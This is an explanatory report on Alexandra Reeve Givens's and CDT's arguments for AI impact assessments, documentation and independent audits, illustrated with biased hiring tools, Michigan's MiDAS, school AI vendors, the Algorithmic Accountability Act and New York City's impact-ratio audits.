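# Alexandra Reeve Givens on AI audits, impact assessments and accountability mechanisms

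## Why Givens wants outside checks on AI decisions

Alexandra Reeve Givens is president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology for about thirty years. She told a House committee that CDT publishes research, advises federal and state lawmakers, writes material for people such as workers and school administrators, and presses companies directly (Givens, 2026, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*). She was previously chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee and founding executive director of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, according to the hearing record *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023). She still led CDT in November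 2026, when she was interviewed about the election results for *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) and complained of lawmakers who "sit idly by" while AI reshapes the country.

Much of Givens's testimony to Congress concerns software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. She calls these high-risk settings. She wants the companies involved to test their systems, write down what they find and show it to somebody outside the company. Givens (2023) made this argument to the Senate homeland security committee on 8 March 2023 in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*.

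### The terms, applied to one hiring tool

Suppose a software firm builds a program that scores resumes, and a retail chain buys it to decide which job applicants get an interview. The software firm is the developer, and the retail chain is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people. A state agency that bought the same program to fill vacancies would also be a deployer.

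Documentation is a written record of which resumes the developer trained the tool on, how the scoring works, what tests the developer ran, what the tool does badly and which jobs it suits. An impact assessment is a structured analysis, usually by the developer or deployer itself, of what the tool does, whom it could harm and what the company has done about it. In an audit, someone examines the tool, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether the tool passes over women more often than men with similar experience, and by how much.

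An audit needs a standard to measure against, while an assessment can be more open-ended. Neither term specifies who does the work, and a developer can audit itself. People in the field also use the two terms loosely. In 2023, Givens spoke of a possible mandate for "algorithmic impact assessments or algorithmic audits" without choosing between them.

### The cases she put to the Senate

Her main example was hiring. She explained that the developers of many hiring tools look for traits shared by a company's "successful" employees, then score applicants on those traits. If the company has mostly hired one sort of person, the tool will tend to favor similar applicants.

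Givens gave three examples, all from press reports. One resume screener raised a candidate's score if the name was "Jared" and the word "lacrosse" appeared on the resume, though neither affects job performance. Amazon scrapped a screening tool it was developing after finding that it marked down resumes that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams. In a test for *MIT Technology Review*, a reporter answered an English-language automated video interview in German and was rated a 73% personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the company said the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice". But intonation varies with age, gender, nationality and disability, so an employer who rejects people on that basis may be breaking the law.

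The cases point to different remedies. Amazon found the fault itself, which supports internal testing, at least where a company looks hard and is willing to drop the product. It took an outsider to try a test as simple as answering the video interview in the wrong language. But she could show only that the score seemed to have little to do with what she said. She had to rely on the company's account of what the program was measuring.

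Three stories cannot show how common such failures are, and nobody seems to know how widely the tools are used. Givens cited a 2022 survey in which nearly one in four organisations reported using automation or AI in human resources. Three months later, in comments to a federal agency titled *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, CDT staff Adler, Jain and colleagues (2023) cited one survey that put the figure at 83% of US employers and another in which 69% used AI or data analytics in recruitment and hiring. These surveys asked different questions of different people, and the CDT staff called the evidence anecdotal and unscientific, which they blamed on the near-total absence of any duty to disclose. That explanation is fair, but it also means that the case for disclosure rests partly on harms nobody has counted.

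Givens's example from government is MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used between 2013 and 2015 to find fraud in benefit claims. She says it wrongly classified the applications of 20,000 to 40,000 people as fraudulent, partly because of errors in how it linked databases. The state garnished wages and levied bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt. Adler and colleagues cite roughly 48,000 accusations, five times as many as under the previous system, and a state review that found 93% of them wrong. That would be nearly 45,000 people, more than the top of Givens's range.

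Michigan announced a $20 million settlement in 2022, after seven years of litigation. If the state had divided that money among all the people in Givens's estimate, each would have received between $500 and $1,000, which is little compensation for someone who went bankrupt. MiDAS also shows why she speaks of "AI or automated systems" together. Bad database links are an old kind of error, and a rule that covered only the latest machine learning would miss them.

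### Four lessons and the duties they lead to

Givens drew four lessons from the hiring cases, and each supports a different duty.

Givens began with the scale of the harm. A prejudiced recruiter, her "bad apple", does damage in one office, while a program repeats its error on every application it processes. If many employers buy the same program, the error can spread across an entire sector, and a candidate rejected by one firm faces it again at the next. A numerical result also seems more objective than a recruiter's hunch. Companies therefore have a duty to test their tools before release. In her spoken statement, as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recorded it, Givens said of these tools that companies "must first analyze and document how they work". The timing matters because MiDAS ran for about two years, and an accountability system that relies on complaints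 would have caught the fault only after thousands of people had lost money.

Givens also argued that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The retail chain in the example has no laboratory, yet it must either do its own analysis or believe the vendor. Givens said that the statements some vendors publish about their testing "fall far short" on close inspection. She cited her CDT colleague Matthew Scherer, who had found that the competencies the vendor HireVue claimed to measure had no firm tie to the duties of particular jobs. The market can't be relied on to correct this, even though employers want to hire well, because they never learn how the rejected candidates would have done, and a poor screener can look adequate for years. Buyers are owed documentation that a non-expert can use, backed by common methods of measurement so that they can compare vendors' claims. Givens looked to government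 for much of this, particularly the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just published a voluntary risk framework, and agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which know their own sectors. She added that a company that misdescribes how well its product works may already be committing a deceptive trade practice.

Applicants are worse off still, because they often do not know that a program is assessing them. Adler and colleagues point out that a disabled applicant who does not know what a video or game-based test measures cannot tell whether to ask for an accommodation. Regulators and advocates know little more. Givens quoted the research group Upturn, which had found it "simply impossible to fully assess employers' digital hiring practices from the outside". Companies therefore need to tell applicants that a tool is in use and roughly what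 it assesses. Such a notice will not let applicants inspect the training data, so someone with the skill and authority to do that must also see the company's analysis. For this reason Givens spoke well of two federal proposals, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the impact assessment provision in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, though she called such bills "not a solve-all". Under both, developers would test their high-risk systems, disclose how they designed them and share the results with an outside regulator.

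Last, one company builds the tool and many others use it. The developer may have tested its resume screener on applicants for office jobs, while the retail chain runs it on applicants for shop work. Givens concluded that someone must audit these systems repeatedly in the settings where deployers use them. Her stated reason was that AI tools "learn and adapt from their real-time use". This is too strong as a general claim. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who testified beside her, said more carefully in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record that systems keep adapting "in some cases". Her conclusion still holds, because even a program that never changes can go wrong when the applicants or the jobs change.

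Adler and colleagues describe an example from Idaho. In 2011, the state adopted a tool that set budgets for disabled people's home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A judge found that its developers had relied on a small and unrepresentative data set. The state knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year to keep up with costs, but did not recalibrate it. It also had no process for auditing whether the budgets met people's needs.

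It is less clear who should do the repeated auditing. The developer understands the program but does not see the deployer's applicants, while the deployer may not be able to see inside the program. Givens left the question open, saying only that "we need to work through pathways of responsibility".

The argument from scale alone supports only a duty to test, which a company could meet in private. The case for an outside check is that buyers and applicants have to rely on claims they cannot verify. In 2023 Givens mainly had a regulator in mind for that role. When the chairman asked her about "black box" systems, she described the move from internal audits to an external process as something "we also need to think about", according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' transcript. By January 2026 she was asking for assessments by independent auditors.

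### CDT's accountability toolbox

In June 2023, CDT placed these duties within a larger scheme in a long filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability. Givens is not among the CDT staff named as its authors, but they refer readers to her testimony. Adler and colleagues describe an "accountability toolbox" with four parts: transparency, audits and assessments, laws and liability, and government procurement. They say that no single tool is enough and that the four are "mutually reinforcing".

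Transparency comes first because a person has to know that an automated system was involved before she can object to it. It also covers how the developer trained the system and how the system reaches its results. Adler and colleagues use NIST's distinction between explainability, which concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. A rejected applicant might learn that the program weighs gaps in employment but still not know why a gap counted against her for this job.

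Audits and assessments produce the facts that a company would then disclose. Adler and colleagues distinguish checks a company makes before release, such as searching the training data for old patterns of discrimination, from checks made once the system is in use. After release, a "white-box" assessor works with the developer's cooperation and sees the system's inner workings, but may look only where the developer directs. A "black-box" assessor sees only outputs and has no power to fix anything. The German interview was a black-box test with both of these limits.

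The hiring example shows how much the legal part depends on the other two. Federal civil rights law already forbids the retail chain to discriminate, whether or not it uses software. Under federal guidelines nearly fifty years old, employers should also check whether a selection procedure has a disparate impact, meaning that it screens out one group more than another, regardless of the employer's intent. If it does, they should show that the procedure measures something the job requires. Adler and colleagues say that in practice the auditing requirements take effect only when someone suspects discrimination, and without transparency hardly anyone has grounds to suspect it. A rejected applicant who wants to sue generally has to show that similar people outside her group fared better, but she cannot see their scores and may not know that applicants were scored. Agencies have more power but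 are slow. The housing department began investigating Meta's housing advertisements in 2018, and the settlement came in 2022.

Audits also depend on liability, because if nobody is liable, a company has little reason to look for faults that it would then have to disclose. Adler and colleagues report that employers point to vendors' claims about validity and bias testing, while vendors blame employers for relying too heavily on the product. Civil rights standards that CDT published with other groups in December 2022 would place duties on both, so that neither could shift responsibility to the other, and would require an audit before deployment and another every year.

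Procurement is the accountability mechanism that needs no new duty on private companies. An agency that wants a hiring tool can require bidders, in its request for proposals, to document how they designed the tool, trained it and tested it for bias. Vendors who want the contract will comply, and private buyers may come to expect the same documentation. But Adler and colleagues concede that agencies are short of technical staff, and so they too rely on vendors' assurances. Agencies can also avoid these checks by deciding that a product is not AI. NASA had three definitions of AI, and its personnel used whichever best matched their own understanding.

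## Impact assessments, documentation and disclosure

An agency can require documentation in a contract, but a small employer or a single school rarely has the bargaining power to do so. At a Senate AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023, one of a series of meetings about AI legislation, Givens asked Congress to make documentation a legal duty. The law she proposed in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023) would require developers and deployers to examine how their AI tools work, account for the risks and record what they had done to reduce them. They would have to repeat this work wherever the system was in use and share enough of it for buyers, affected people, regulators and the public to understand the dangers.

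### The assessment, step by step

Her request is only one paragraph long, but the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022) contains much of the missing detail. It summarizes one of the two bills she had presented as models that March.

Suppose a company sells a school district a program that reads students' essays and recommends which students should take an extra reading class. The company licenses the program's language model from a large AI firm. The company is the developer and the district is the deployer.

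The company first writes down which model the program runs on, which essays the company used to adapt that model, and how teachers chose students for the class before. The bill asked for a description of the old process, and without one nobody can tell whether the program is an improvement. The company also has to describe the system as a whole, because a component may behave differently when combined with others, as Winecoff and Bogen (2024) explain in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*.

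Next the company works out whom the program could harm. A student who is still learning English may write like a weak reader, be placed in a class she does not need and miss science to attend it. Teachers in the district would probably think of this risk before the company's engineers. The bill required companies to consult people inside and outside the firm as far as possible.

Then the company tests the program, say on 250 students whom teachers judge to be good readers, 50 of them still learning English. The program wrongly recommends the reading class for ten of the English learners and ten of the other 200. The company could truthfully advertise that the program is right about 92% of good readers, but that figure doesn't show that the error rate is 20% for English learners and 5% for everyone else.

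Once the company finds the gap, it has to address it. It could adapt the model again with more essays by English learners, or tell schools not to use the program on those students. It could also have a teacher confirm each recommendation, though that helps only if teachers feel free to overrule the program. The bill would have required companies to try to remove or reduce any likely serious harm, and to consider restricting some uses.

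The company should keep its records as it goes. Winecoff and Bogen report that when staff reconstruct records later, they forget things and make mistakes. The company then sends its findings to whoever is entitled to them.

The last step is to repeat the exercise in the schools, because the district's students may write shorter essays than the test group, or the AI firm may replace the program's underlying model.

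Responsibility is most likely to get lost at this point, as with hiring tools. The district knows how well the students read by spring but may have nobody to analyse the results, and the company sees them only if the district shares them. Neither can easily question the AI firm. Winecoff and Bogen note that an organisation building on another's model may be unable to ask the original developers about anything their documents leave out.

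The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have closed only part of this gap. It covered businesses under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. A public school district would probably have fallen outside it, leaving the company to assess a setting it could not observe. A later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, has a separate section on relationships between developers and deployers. Whatever the law requires, the company and the district would still need a contract in which the district promises to provide outcome data and the company promises to analyse it.

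### The two model bills

The Algorithmic Accountability Act applied to "critical decisions", which affect a person's access to, or the cost of, things such as education, jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. It covered large companies that used automated systems to make such decisions and companies that supplied those systems. The size threshold was lower for suppliers. The FTC was to write the detailed rules.

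Each company would have done its own assessment and kept the full record. The FTC would have received a summary of the system's purpose, data, performance and likely harms, and of what the company had done about those harms. The public would have seen less, through a registry listing data sources, broad performance figures and, where one existed, the way to contest a decision. A company could have published its whole assessment. According to the U.S. Senate summary, the bill would also have given the FTC 75 new staff and allowed state attorneys general to sue.

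The bill's drafters conceded that there were no settled norms for what counts as "good enough", so the bill would have let a company skip a step it could not carry out, provided it recorded the omission and gave a reason. This is sensible while methods are immature, and a regulator could learn a lot from the reasons companies give. But the strength of the duty would have depended on the FTC's willingness to reject bad reasons.

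Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the House version on 3 February 2022 with 38 cosponsors, all Democrats. It went to a subcommittee the next day and got no further, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). Sponsors reintroduced the bill in September 2023 and again in June 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden's version went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was a general privacy bill with an assessment clause. It would have barred most companies from using personal data to discriminate by characteristics such as race or gender, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Any "large data holder" whose algorithm could harm people would have had to assess it, according to TechTarget, and developers would have had to evaluate an algorithm's design before deployment. Givens said both bills would send the analysis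 to an outside regulator. Limiting the assessment to large data holders would have exempted small firms, perhaps including the company in the example, regardless of how many students it sorted.

This bill had support from both parties. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The committee did not file its report until 30 December, in the last days of that Congress, and the bill never became law. Its failure is poor evidence about the appeal of impact assessments, since earlier privacy bills had stalled over whether federal law should override state law and whether individuals could sue.

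### Who needs to see what

Both bills gave the regulator more information than they gave anyone else. The regulator needs more because it has to judge whether the company did the work properly. In the reading example, it would want the test results for each group, the company's choice of test students, the fixes the company rejected and the steps the company left out.

The district has a narrower question, whether the program will work for its own students. It needs to know the program's intended use, known limits and error rates for students like its own, in a form that lets it compare rival programs. Adler and colleagues point to standard formats that could help: datasheets for training data, model cards for individual models, and system cards for the products built around them. Because the district is buying a system, it would learn little from the AI firm's model card about whether the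 reading recommendations are sound.

An error table would be of little use to a student placed in the class or to her parents. They need to know that a program made the recommendation, what information it used, why it picked her and whom to ask for a second opinion. Givens asked for similar information for workers in her testimony to the House Committee on Education and Workforce on 14 January 2026. Employers would have to tell workers which decisions the tool informs, what personal data it analyses and how, and how to get a disability accommodation, and explain any decision that went against them.

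Publication helps the public, including researchers and journalists, by letting them compare many systems, which was the registry's purpose. But Adler and colleagues warn that officials could use mandatory transparency for social media to pressure platforms over what they allow people to say. That concern applies less to a program that sorts students, but it is a reason to tailor disclosure duties to particular uses.

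### Whether documentation works

These duties rest on the assumption that written records change what people do. In 2024, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen, who both worked at CDT, examined that assumption by reviewing 37 proposed methods for documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence about such methods in use. They chose the publications for relevance and interpreted them qualitatively, so they could not estimate the size of any effect.

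Winecoff and Bogen identified four ways documentation might help: it could inform the people who use a system later, help teams talk to each other about risk, prompt developers to think about ethics, and improve development in general. They found little direct evidence that it improves governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals had empirical evidence about their implementation, and for most of the rest someone had only filled in the form to show that it could be done. In the edition that CDT published, they described the evidence as "mixed support". This admission is credible because CDT campaigns for documentation.

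One study they cite gave documentation about a data set to some practitioners but not others. Those who had it were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. But the others often recognised similar concerns once a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. In the reading example, a document might lead the company's engineers to notice the English learners but not to fix anything.

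Many records are also of poor quality. Developers in a hurry copy text from the documents of other systems or leave questions blank, partly because good documentation does little for their chances of promotion. Fewer than 30% of publicly available model cards contain evaluation results, which are what a buyer most needs. The share is probably higher for commercial products, because hobbyists and students also post models online. Some developers wrongly write that bias is not relevant to their work. Others may leave out a risk because they fear that a lawyer or reporter will read about it, and a duty to disclose could make them more likely to do so.

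Readers can also misunderstand documentation. In one study, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used it to assess a model's risks could not correctly say what the model was for. A school administrator could easily make the same mistake. Winecoff and Bogen report that people understand a system better when they can try it out or choose how much detail to see, though too many options can overwhelm them.

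Their findings support Givens's case on one point, which is that organisations typically prioritise documentation only when a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Voluntary guidance is therefore unlikely to produce much documentation, while a mandate would produce at least some. Its quality would depend on how specific the mandate is and whether anyone checks the documents. Givens warned in 2023 against letting companies certify themselves.

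### Schools and workplaces in January 2026

Givens gave the House committee new material on both settings. On hiring, she cited a 2024 study in which ChatGPT consistently ranked resumes lower when they listed disability-related honours and credentials. She also cited a 2023 settlement with an employer whose software rejected applicants above an age cutoff of 55 or 60. A simple test would have exposed the age cutoff, but the disability effect is harder to find because a tester has to think of comparing otherwise identical resumes.

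Givens asked for independent auditors to assess workplace tools before deployment and regularly afterwards. They would examine whether the tool measures what it should, what risks it poses to workers' rights, privacy and safety, and whether an alternative would work better. Most testing leaves out the comparison with alternatives, which matters because an accurate tool can still be worse than a short work sample.

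For schools, she drew on CDT's national polling for the 2024–25 school year, in which 85% of teachers and 86% of students said they had used AI. Nine in ten teachers said their school used software to monitor students' online activity. Among teachers at schools with such software, 51% knew of a student who had got into trouble because of it, and 25% knew of one whom law enforcement had contacted. Several teachers may have had the same student in mind, so these figures don't measure how often students are harmed. They suggest that a false alarm can be serious, and a district choosing such software would want to know how often it raises one.

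At the hearing, she listed questions that vendors should answer publicly but usually do not, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive. The questions were whether learning science supports the tool, whether the vendor has tested it for bias, whether the tool has suitable guardrails for young people, and how it protects security and privacy.

Her written testimony pointed to a longer list from CDT. Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur (2025), in *Opening the Book*, set out eight things that a vendor should make public. For the reading program they would be:

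- what the program is for and where schools should not use it;
- which AI model it runs on;
- how the developers trained it, and on what data;
- how the company adapted it for schools;
- what tests the company ran and what they found;
- how it protects student data;
- who in the company decides ethical questions, and how;
- whether an administrator can find all this in one place, in plain language.

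CDT scored the public information of more than 100 education companies against the list, and the average score was 4 out of 16. Companies did best at stating uses and limits and at making information easy to find. Givens said they were particularly weak on testing and on adaptation for schools. The score covers only what companies publish, and some may tell a district more during a sale, but a small district that does not know what to ask would get only the published information.

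In September 2026, a scan of education companies by EdReports (2026), an organisation that reviews school curricula, found a related gap. Vendors often cite research on an established product that was done before the product had AI features. The company in the example might own a reading course supported by a good trial, but that trial would not be evidence that the new program picks the right students for the course.

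### The burden on innovation

Republicans at the January hearing objected to moving quickly. The committee's chair, Tim Walberg, said that Congress should not "rush into sweeping new rules and regulations", and that schools and employers had to keep pace with innovation while maintaining trust, safety and privacy. Adeel Khan, the founder of MagicSchool AI, which sells AI tools to schools, took a position between Walberg's and Givens's. He said that shared standards and guardrails were necessary, but that the most constructive federal role was to protect children and to pay for training, evidence and procurement guidance so that districts could adopt AI responsibly, according to K-12 Dive.

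The case against mandatory assessments is strongest for small firms, because much of an assessment's cost does not depend on the firm's size. A hypothetical $50,000 assessment would equal 5% of annual sales for a software company with $1 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with $500 million. A mandate could therefore make it harder for small firms to compete with the large companies it was meant to restrain.

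At the Insight Forum in 2023, Givens said that critics too often dismissed concern about AI's risks as "anti-innovation", and that Congress should reject the idea that dealing with harms holds innovation back. Her main argument was that baseline standards would give customers grounds for trust, which would help good products sell. She described a small business owner choosing a hiring tool with "no meaningful rubric or visibility" to judge whether it might discriminate, even though the owner bears the legal risk. People deciding whether to use generative AI likewise had to rely on company claims that were hard to judge. She added that analysing risk should be part of normal business, and that a law would stop careful firms from losing out to careless ones.

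This is a good answer for small firms that buy AI, which far outnumber those that build it, but only a partial one for small firms that sell it. An honest newcomer can gain by proving that its reading program works better than a famous rival's, but only if buyers can understand the proof, and Winecoff and Bogen's evidence on non-technical readers is discouraging. The newcomer also pays for the assessment before it has made a sale. Calling the work normal business practice does not help much either, because many firms do not do it and would face the whole cost as a new expense. Givens gave no estimate of that cost.

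Givens wanted public funding, including for research into testing methods, "to help companies of all sizes" meet the rules. Standard forms would also help. In a draft on documentation meant for voluntary use, NIST said that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expected standard practices to reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read the documents.

Both model bills exempted firms below a certain size. That protects newcomers, but a small firm can still do widespread harm, since a ten-person company can sort students in two hundred districts. A better rule would tie the duty to the decision at stake and the number of people it affects, and give small vendors a standard form, free test data and more time. Compliance would still cost them money, and some products with thin margins might never reach the market. That is a reasonable burden for a program that decides which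 children miss science, but Congress should find out how large the burden is before it sets the rule.

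## Independent audits and how they fail

An assessment requirement costs money but achieves little if a company can comply by signing a form. In her October 2023 statement to the Insight Forum, Givens told senators not to let companies "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards" that did nothing about the actual risks.

Givens objected both to self-certification and to vague standards, and each problem needs its own remedy. Suppose a law tells employers to test their hiring software regularly for unfair bias. A retail chain could run one weak test a year and truthfully certify that it complies. An outside auditor would not help much, because under such a vague law the auditor would have to accept the same test. A precise standard is not enough either if the company does its own testing, since it can choose the data on which its software does best.

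### HireVue's statement and its audit

HireVue sells video interviews scored by software. Matthew Scherer's complaint about job duties, which Givens had cited to the Senate that March, came from the critique he wrote for CDT in 2022 of HireVue's "explainability statement". A vendor can explain exactly how it scores a trait such as adaptability without showing whether that trait makes someone better at the job, such as packing boxes in a warehouse.

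HireVue had also hired an outside auditor, the firm ORCAA, to check its claims about bias. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, was not much reassured, because readers had to accept a legal agreement to see the auditor's report, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how it described the findings. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) contrasts this with an audit of pymetrics, another AI hiring company, by academic researchers. They published their contract, the audit protocol, the data-sharing agreement and the budget. Pymetrics funded the audit through a research grant to their university, paid before the company received the results. The contract let pymetrics withhold proprietary information but not edit or suppress the findings.

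Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for an apparent conflict of interest. They may have been right, but they could at least read the terms. Both audits covered only claims about bias, so neither would have been relevant to a complaint like Scherer's about job duties.

### Bogen's two scales

Bogen argues that readers can learn little about what an assessor did from words such as "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). She sorts assessments by scope, or how narrow the assessor's question is, and by how much control the company has over the work. The table applies her four scopes to the retail chain's resume screener.

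| Scope | What the assessor does | The main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Asks applicants, recruiters and engineers what harm the program might do, with no fixed list | The company can steer the work away from awkward topics, and nobody can easily say whether it was thorough |
| Structured | Works through a set list of possible harms | A harm that is not on the list may go unexamined |
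| Focused | Studies one harm in depth, such as discrimination, from the training data to the recruiters' behaviour | Without agreed methods, a company can miss part of the problem and still claim to have investigated it |
| Specific | Calculates one measure and compares it with a benchmark | The measure may be a poor stand-in for the harm |

Specific tests can be very effective at getting companies to act. In the Gender Shades study, researchers compared how often facial analysis programs misclassified the gender of people of different genders and skin tones. Three major providers then substantially reduced the gaps between groups, which the researchers credit to their narrow measure. But specific tests require someone to know what to measure. When social scientists did an open-ended study of an AI system in a hospital, they found that nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations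 and passing them on, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

Bogen considers independence by asking who chooses the system and the questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the assessor hopes for more work. She doesn't dismiss self-assessment, because a company's own staff have the best access and can fix a fault before release. But she reports that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal tests, and that their lawyers may resist putting them in writing. Internal tests can therefore improve a product without giving outsiders much reason to trust it.

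A paid outside assessor can see internal documents and confirm a company's claims, but the hope of future contracts may soften the findings. In 2023, Adler and colleagues identified a related problem, which is that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire more superficial ones. This can happen without any auditor behaving dishonestly, and it leaves strict auditors with less work.

Academics and journalists can choose their own questions and publish their findings, but they may misread a system they can see only from outside. The reporter who answered a video interview in German had this difficulty. Adler and colleagues suggested having auditing firms examine the sensitive material and independent experts check the firms' work.

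Rules on conflicts of interest are another possible remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to the company's next model after a harsh report. His main example is hypothetical, so it shows what the rules would permit, not that any evaluator has slanted a finding. His concern about access is still serious, because disclosure does not remove the incentive to go easy on the company.

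### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was one of the first laws to require independent audits of algorithms. Companies must have an auditor measure a hiring tool's impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the retail chain, and the program selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 60/200 = 0.30 and 40/200 = 0.20, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. In US employment testing, a ratio below 0.80 is generally considered a warning sign. The program would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

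The calculation is easy to check and hard to dispute, but the ratio does not reflect how many people applied, so two vendors' figures may be less comparable than they look. If the program had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.67, and selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.83, above the usual threshold. If the program ignored sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 3% of the time with 400 applicants but about 70% of the time with 40.

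Bogen warns against relying on measurements that leave out such uncertainty, and experts can disagree about how to include it. In a fair-lending review of the loan company Upstart, the independent monitor looked for an equally accurate lending model with less disparate impact. The monitor and Upstart reached an impasse, largely over how to treat statistical uncertainty in the measurements.

The ratio also does not show whether the program measures ability to do the job. A program that picked applicants by lottery would be useless for hiring, but its ratio would usually be close to 1 on a large pool. Nor does a low ratio prove unlawful discrimination, because the program may be measuring something the job requires.

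The civil rights standards that CDT published with other groups in 2022 would fill this gap. According to Adler and colleagues, employers and vendors would have to list the essential functions of each job and give objective evidence, beyond a correlation, that the tool directly measures ability to perform them. An auditor applying that standard would have had to take up Scherer's question about HireVue. Such an audit would also cost far more than one that only divides two percentages, because someone has to study each job.

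The city's audits also leave out disability, comparing applicants only by sex, race and ethnicity. Givens had argued in *Slate* in 2020 that ordinary bias tests miss disability, and adding one more category to the calculation would not solve the problem. If 20 of 400 applicants are disabled and the program selects 5 of them, their selection rate is 25%. If everyone else's rate is also 25%, the ratio is 1. Yet the program may have rejected all four applicants with speech impairments because it scores fluency, while treating the other 16 disabled applicants well. Four people are too few for a meaningful selection rate. Many disabled applicants also do not tell employers about a disability, and someone who cannot use the test at all may give up before the program records a result.

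Federal practice offers little help here because the government's employee selection guidelines, as Adler and colleagues note, predate the Americans with Disabilities Act. A better audit would have people with different disabilities try the test, and would check whether the employer offers a workable alternative. In Bogen's terms this is a focused assessment, and it does not produce a single number that a city agency can compare across employers.

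In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two co-authors say that the New York law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The ratio is still useful, because even a flawed measure can, in Bogen's own view in 2025, help an enforcement agency decide where to investigate. A ratio of 0.67 among 400 applicants is a good reason to ask an employer questions, though a ratio of 0.95 would not prove that the tool is fair.

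### What happens after a bad result

An audit can be accurate without changing what a company does. CDT's Miranda Bogen said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) repeated the remark in November, before a panel on catastrophic risk at which she was due to speak. Bogen also knows the problem from the company side because she led responsible AI strategy at Meta.

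Meta agreed to an audit with legal force behind it in 2022, when it settled the government's claims of discriminatory housing advertising. The Justice Department required Meta to engage an outside reviewer to verify whether the company's ad delivery system met measures written into the settlement. Meta therefore knew what it had to achieve, and the government could enforce the agreement.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a weaker arrangement, though its audits cover far more. The largest online platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year, and the auditor's verdict is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the auditor must suggest improvements and a timetable. Bogen doubts that this will produce the right changes, because the law does not set concrete expectations for how platforms should deal with particular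 risks.

Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a bad result before the audit begins. Adler and colleagues insist that this should not be the auditor. They want the affected groups to have a say in how much a program's performance may vary by race or gender before it counts as biased, because that is a value judgment. An auditor who wrote the standard and sold the audit would also have a commercial reason to make the standard easy to meet.

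Bogen and her co-authors warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks and harms, or could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a vendor whose product has passed a narrow audit can show the certificate to a buyer, a reporter or a judge, and may be in a stronger position than if there had been no audit.

### Whether outside audits are premature

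Business groups accept some of Givens's programme. In April 2026 Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the hiring-software company Workday, told an Illinois Senate subcommittee that the law should require both developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, and that the state attorney general should enforce this requirement. But she opposed relying on third-party audits (Pensyl 2026, *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*). She said that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that the standards are still being developed, so the quality of audits would vary greatly. She added that auditors might need trade secrets or consumers' personal data, and that giving them access to the AI system itself could create security risks.

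Her description of the field is largely accurate, and CDT's own staff say similar things. Adler and colleagues called formal algorithm audits by trained auditors "nascent" in 2023. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, Gueorguieva, Bogen and O’Shaughnessy (2026) wrote that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems and the practices behind them, as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

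The weaknesses of independent audits don't justify leaving companies to check themselves. If there is no agreed way to measure bias in a resume screener, the vendor's own team faces the same difficulty as an outside auditor and also has a stake in the result. In *independent evaluations*, part of its report on AI accountability, NTIA judged internal evaluations to be more mature than independent ones at the time, but thought self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient because companies may be more forgiving of themselves.

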